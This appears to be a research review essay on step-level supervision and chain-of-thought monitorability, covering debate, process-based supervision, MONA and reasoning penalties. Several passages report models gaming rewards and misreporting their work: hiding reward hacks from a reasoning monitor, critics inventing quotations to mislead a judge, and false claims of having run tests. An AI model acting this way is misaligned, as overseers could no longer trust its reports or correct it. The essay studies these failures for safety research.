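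Kenton and colleagues' main explanation is the difficulty of the problems. They note that the July solver could already solve most of its problems before training. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of its debates, and has to mislead the judge to win more. At the accuracies in the DeepMind runs, an honest critic could win about a quarter of its debates. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has varied difficulty, judge strength and reply length separately.

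The studies also differ on whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic, but in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, an ordinary prompted critic gave nearly all of the benefit. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions that a model would already write, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can develop a trick and use it on every problem, as DeepMind's solver did with its impersonations. Kenton and colleagues found further signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the data, where learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver finds a trick that works on both the critic and the judge.

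In both training experiments, the critic's reward depended on the judge's verdict, whether or not the critic's objection was true. A separate check on the objection, like DeepSeek's meta-verification, could remove the reward for an invented quotation if the checker was harder to fool than the judge.

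## Whether rewarding written steps keeps them honest: the Gemini 4 Argon training run

In DeepMind's debates, the solver and the critic reasoned privately before writing to the judge, whose verdict depended only on what they wrote. A reward for written steps likewise depends only on the text. For people who want to supervise steps mainly for safety, it matters whether that text stays an accurate record of how the model works.

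### The safety case for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for the research organisation Ought, make this case. They place AI systems on a spectrum from those trained as a whole on their final results to process-based systems, which Ought defines as "built on human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps".

Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had no record of similar telescopes succeeding. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI systems for the same reason. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for papers, check each study's population and risk of bias, discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. People can judge each short task separately.

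This would help with questions whose results arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over decades. It would also remove a reason to cheat, since a capable system trained on results will eventually tamper with the measurement if that is easier than doing the task. People may avoid this if they understand the role of every component and train each one only on how well it fills that role.

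By this standard, some of the methods in earlier sections are less process-based than they look. Math-Shepherd and PRIME reward every step, but they derive those rewards from final answers, so a step's reward depends on the answer it leads to. DeepSeekMath-V2 is closer to what Ought had in mind, because its verifier evaluates the argument itself.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure to train systems on results instead. Developers can almost always raise a system's overall score by adjusting its parts to improve that score, but the parts then stop making sense on their own. This happened in both computer vision and language processing. They also accept that every neural network is trained on results to some extent, so they want to limit how much computation happens where nobody can interpret it.

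### The thinking between the steps

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that each written step is the outcome of unsupervised thinking. He imagines an AI working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors used in cars, that alternates between thinking and printing a step. The supervisors see only the printed steps and have to hope that these describe the thinking. At first, he thought calling this process-based was "almost a shell game".

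Most of Byrnes's criticism concerns Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, which isn't meant to control the thinking. The AI may think unseen for hours, as long as it can't affect the outside world in the meantime. When it proposes an action, people sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out, and their judgment is used to train only the thinking since the previous proposal. Suppose the AI slightly manipulates someone and the project goes better as a result. Training on results would reinforce the manipulation, but training on judgments made beforehand would not. Byrnes agrees that the method solves this problem.

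He doubts such an AI would be safe or useful. It learns to make proposals that look good to an auditor, so its explanations could become disinformation wherever the auditor can't check them. It could also develop long-term goals of its own during the unsupervised thinking.

The auditor's ignorance limits what the AI can learn to do. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. To reward this properly, the auditor has to recognise it as the one useful proposal among thousands that look similar, which might mean redoing much of the project. Or suppose the AI asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure. Byrnes thinks an AI trained this way might never accomplish anything significant, although he warns that his argument assumes a different kind of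 AI and might not apply to language models.

The objection about context is fairly weak in mathematics, because a judge can usually find a step's premises on the page, but it is much stronger for agents. For example, the judge that scored Zhao and colleagues' film-editing model gave it credit for looking at the footage again even when it should have been finishing.

### Approval instead of results: MONA

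Byrnes notes that the idea now also goes by the name MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Google DeepMind introduced the method under that name in 2025. MONA replaces the usual sum of an action's own and later rewards with an overseer's approval:

$$
G_t^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k, \qquad G_t^{\text{MONA}} = a_t
$$

Here r_k is the reward at step k, T is the last step, and a_t is the approval for action t. The optimisation is myopic because rewards from later steps are not used to train earlier actions. The overseer can still approve an action for what it is likely to achieve later, so the approval need not be myopic.

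Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary training reinforces weak tests, because programs pass them easily. With MONA, the overseer scores the tests on their quality alone, so the model gains nothing by making them weak unless the overseer fails to notice. However, the model can't discover a good strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't see the strategy's value. MONA also doesn't protect against a single step that misleads the overseer, which is how policies exploited the step scores in earlier sections.

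### A penalty on the reasoning itself

When Google released its model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described what happened to a model's written reasoning when a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to it during training. The training run was small and contributed to no production model, including Argon.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

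If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this rough estimate, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by a tenth. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. But the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning was still of some use to a monitor.

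Google also had a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the other run. One small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The penalty had this effect because a model can avoid it either by solving the problem properly or by taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose a model solves a problem properly 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes the test, and the penalty subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

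| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

The penalty lowers the reward for mentioning the shortcut but not for taking it. The model can learn to leave shortcuts unmentioned without any intention to deceive, because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and in Google's run about one hack in nine already went unmentioned at the start. The incentive to leave them out should be weaker on easy problems, where an honest attempt earns almost as much reward as a shortcut.

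### OpenAI's earlier experiment

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in March 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*, which studied a frontier reasoning model while it trained on programming tasks. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, looked for reward hacking by reading the first model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering. This monitor did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) gives the figures for one hack, which ended the tests early so that they appeared to pass. The monitor caught 60% of cases from the actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

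The OpenAI team then trained a different model with a penalty on its reasoning. The model still cheated, though less than before, but its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating, which removed the evidence that had made the monitor so effective.

The penalty reduced cheating here, whereas signs of hacking increased in Google's run. This makes the penalty more tempting to use, because a developer would see real improvement at first. But the monitor could no longer find the remaining cheating in the reasoning.

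### Private reasoning and solutions written for a reader

Dragan and Popa give the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had already argued that readable reasoning offers a chance to spot an intent to misbehave, but that this chance may be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

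Training still affects the reasoning when its content is not rewarded, because RLVR gives every token the same advantage, including those in the private part. Developers can only avoid rewards that depend on the reasoning's content, and even that is difficult. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning might become harder to monitor. Reasoning can accidentally leak into the graded text. The same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output, so pressure on one may change the other. The paper adds a further cause, rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants.

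Most methods that score steps are meant for solutions that someone will read, where the same kind of pressure can be harmless. For example, a model might compute 16/64 of 200 by cancelling the sixes. If its presented solution is penalized for this, it may learn to write that dividing 16 and 64 by 16 gives 1/4. That derivation is valid even if the model found 1/4 in some other way, so the reader can still rely on it. But if the penalty applies to private reasoning, the model may keep cancelling digits without writing it down. A monitor would then miss the habit, which gives the wrong answer for 16/65.

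Some policies, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained in several of the earlier experiments, don't keep the two apart. It reasons in the solution itself, so rewarding the steps also affects the only reasoning available to monitor. Some steps also report events instead of arguing for a conclusion. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether "I ran the tests and they passed" is true, so a reward for convincing steps favours that sentence even when it is false.

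### Which steps change the answer

Reasoning that nobody has penalised can still mislead a reader about what produced the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared how important each step looks with how much it affects the answer. They stopped each solution after every step, sampled 50 continuations from the same model, and measured the share that reached the model's original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that share. This is the same calculation as the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues, except that the model acts as its own prover and the original answer counts as success even when it is wrong.

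In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. Later it wondered whether the error was in the coordinates of a point. This second remark exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, though the two remarks look equally important.

The team called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the chance by more than ten points. Only 1.8% of the steps in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, passed this test. Other Qwen models tried to identify the consequential steps from the text. Without special training, the best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the rollouts. Critics trained for the task did better, but mostly on solutions with wrong answers. The table shows how many of the top 0.5% of steps in each critic's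 ranking were consequential.

| Final answer | Trained critics | Limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The critics may have succeeded on wrong answers partly because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer, which makes it easy to find. When the critics inspected 2% of steps instead of 0.5%, their precision on wrong answers fell to about half the limit.

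Du and colleagues also found text that looked like reasoning but hardly affected the answer. They asked the 1.7B model, in thinking mode, to judge 100 everyday moral disputes. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses. When the prompt suggested an answer, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time.

These results suggest that a PRM would struggle to predict progress from text. The team's critics did even worse when success meant reaching the correct answer, which is what a progress reward measures. The results are weaker evidence about judging validity, because a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured importance if the model would have reached the right answer from the earlier text anyway. A judge could correctly call such a step valid. The experiments also used small models and mostly mathematics problems, and importance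 might be easier or harder to predict from the text of larger models.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model can also do part of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without any written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning looks like.

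The ability to solve problems without writing improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. For a text of n tokens, it is

$$
\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)
$$

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, so this loss of visibility comes with ordinary progress and needs no penalty on the reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link and asks all frontier laboratories to publish their own figures.

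Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had been more reassuring, reporting that frontier reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought. That may not hold for every developer's models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on such control than all current models, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist. A model that can change its reasoning when told to could probably also learn to do so for a reward.

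Difficult tasks offer some protection against unfaithful reasoning. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, it has to do some of the work in its written steps. As models become able to do more without writing, fewer tasks will offer this protection.

### Why supervise steps anyway

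Rewarding only answers does not keep reasoning honest either. It reinforces any shortcut that reaches the expected result. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues and in those on CoEvo, many faulty steps remained after training with this kind of reward.

Honesty also depends on how the reward treats admissions of fault. In Google's run, the model lost reward when it admitted a shortcut. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer earned more reward for admitting a fatal error than for hiding it, at least when the verifier had also found the error. Because this self-assessment was part of the submitted text, the reward encouraged candour without penalising the model's private reasoning.

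It may even be possible to reward private reasoning safely. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for reasoning C and output Y is

$$
I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)
$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. No monitor approves or rejects the text, so the model gains nothing by avoiding particular words. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it, so a model that drafted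 its final answer word for word would score well even if it gave no reasons.

Step supervision doesn't have to reveal how the model thinks when a reader can check the argument itself, as in mathematics. A proof is sound if each step follows from the ones before it, even if the model guessed the result and worked out the proof afterwards. Experts could grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs from the text alone. But the truth of an agent's report of its actions depends on events outside the text, so a supervisor needs a record of those actions to check it.
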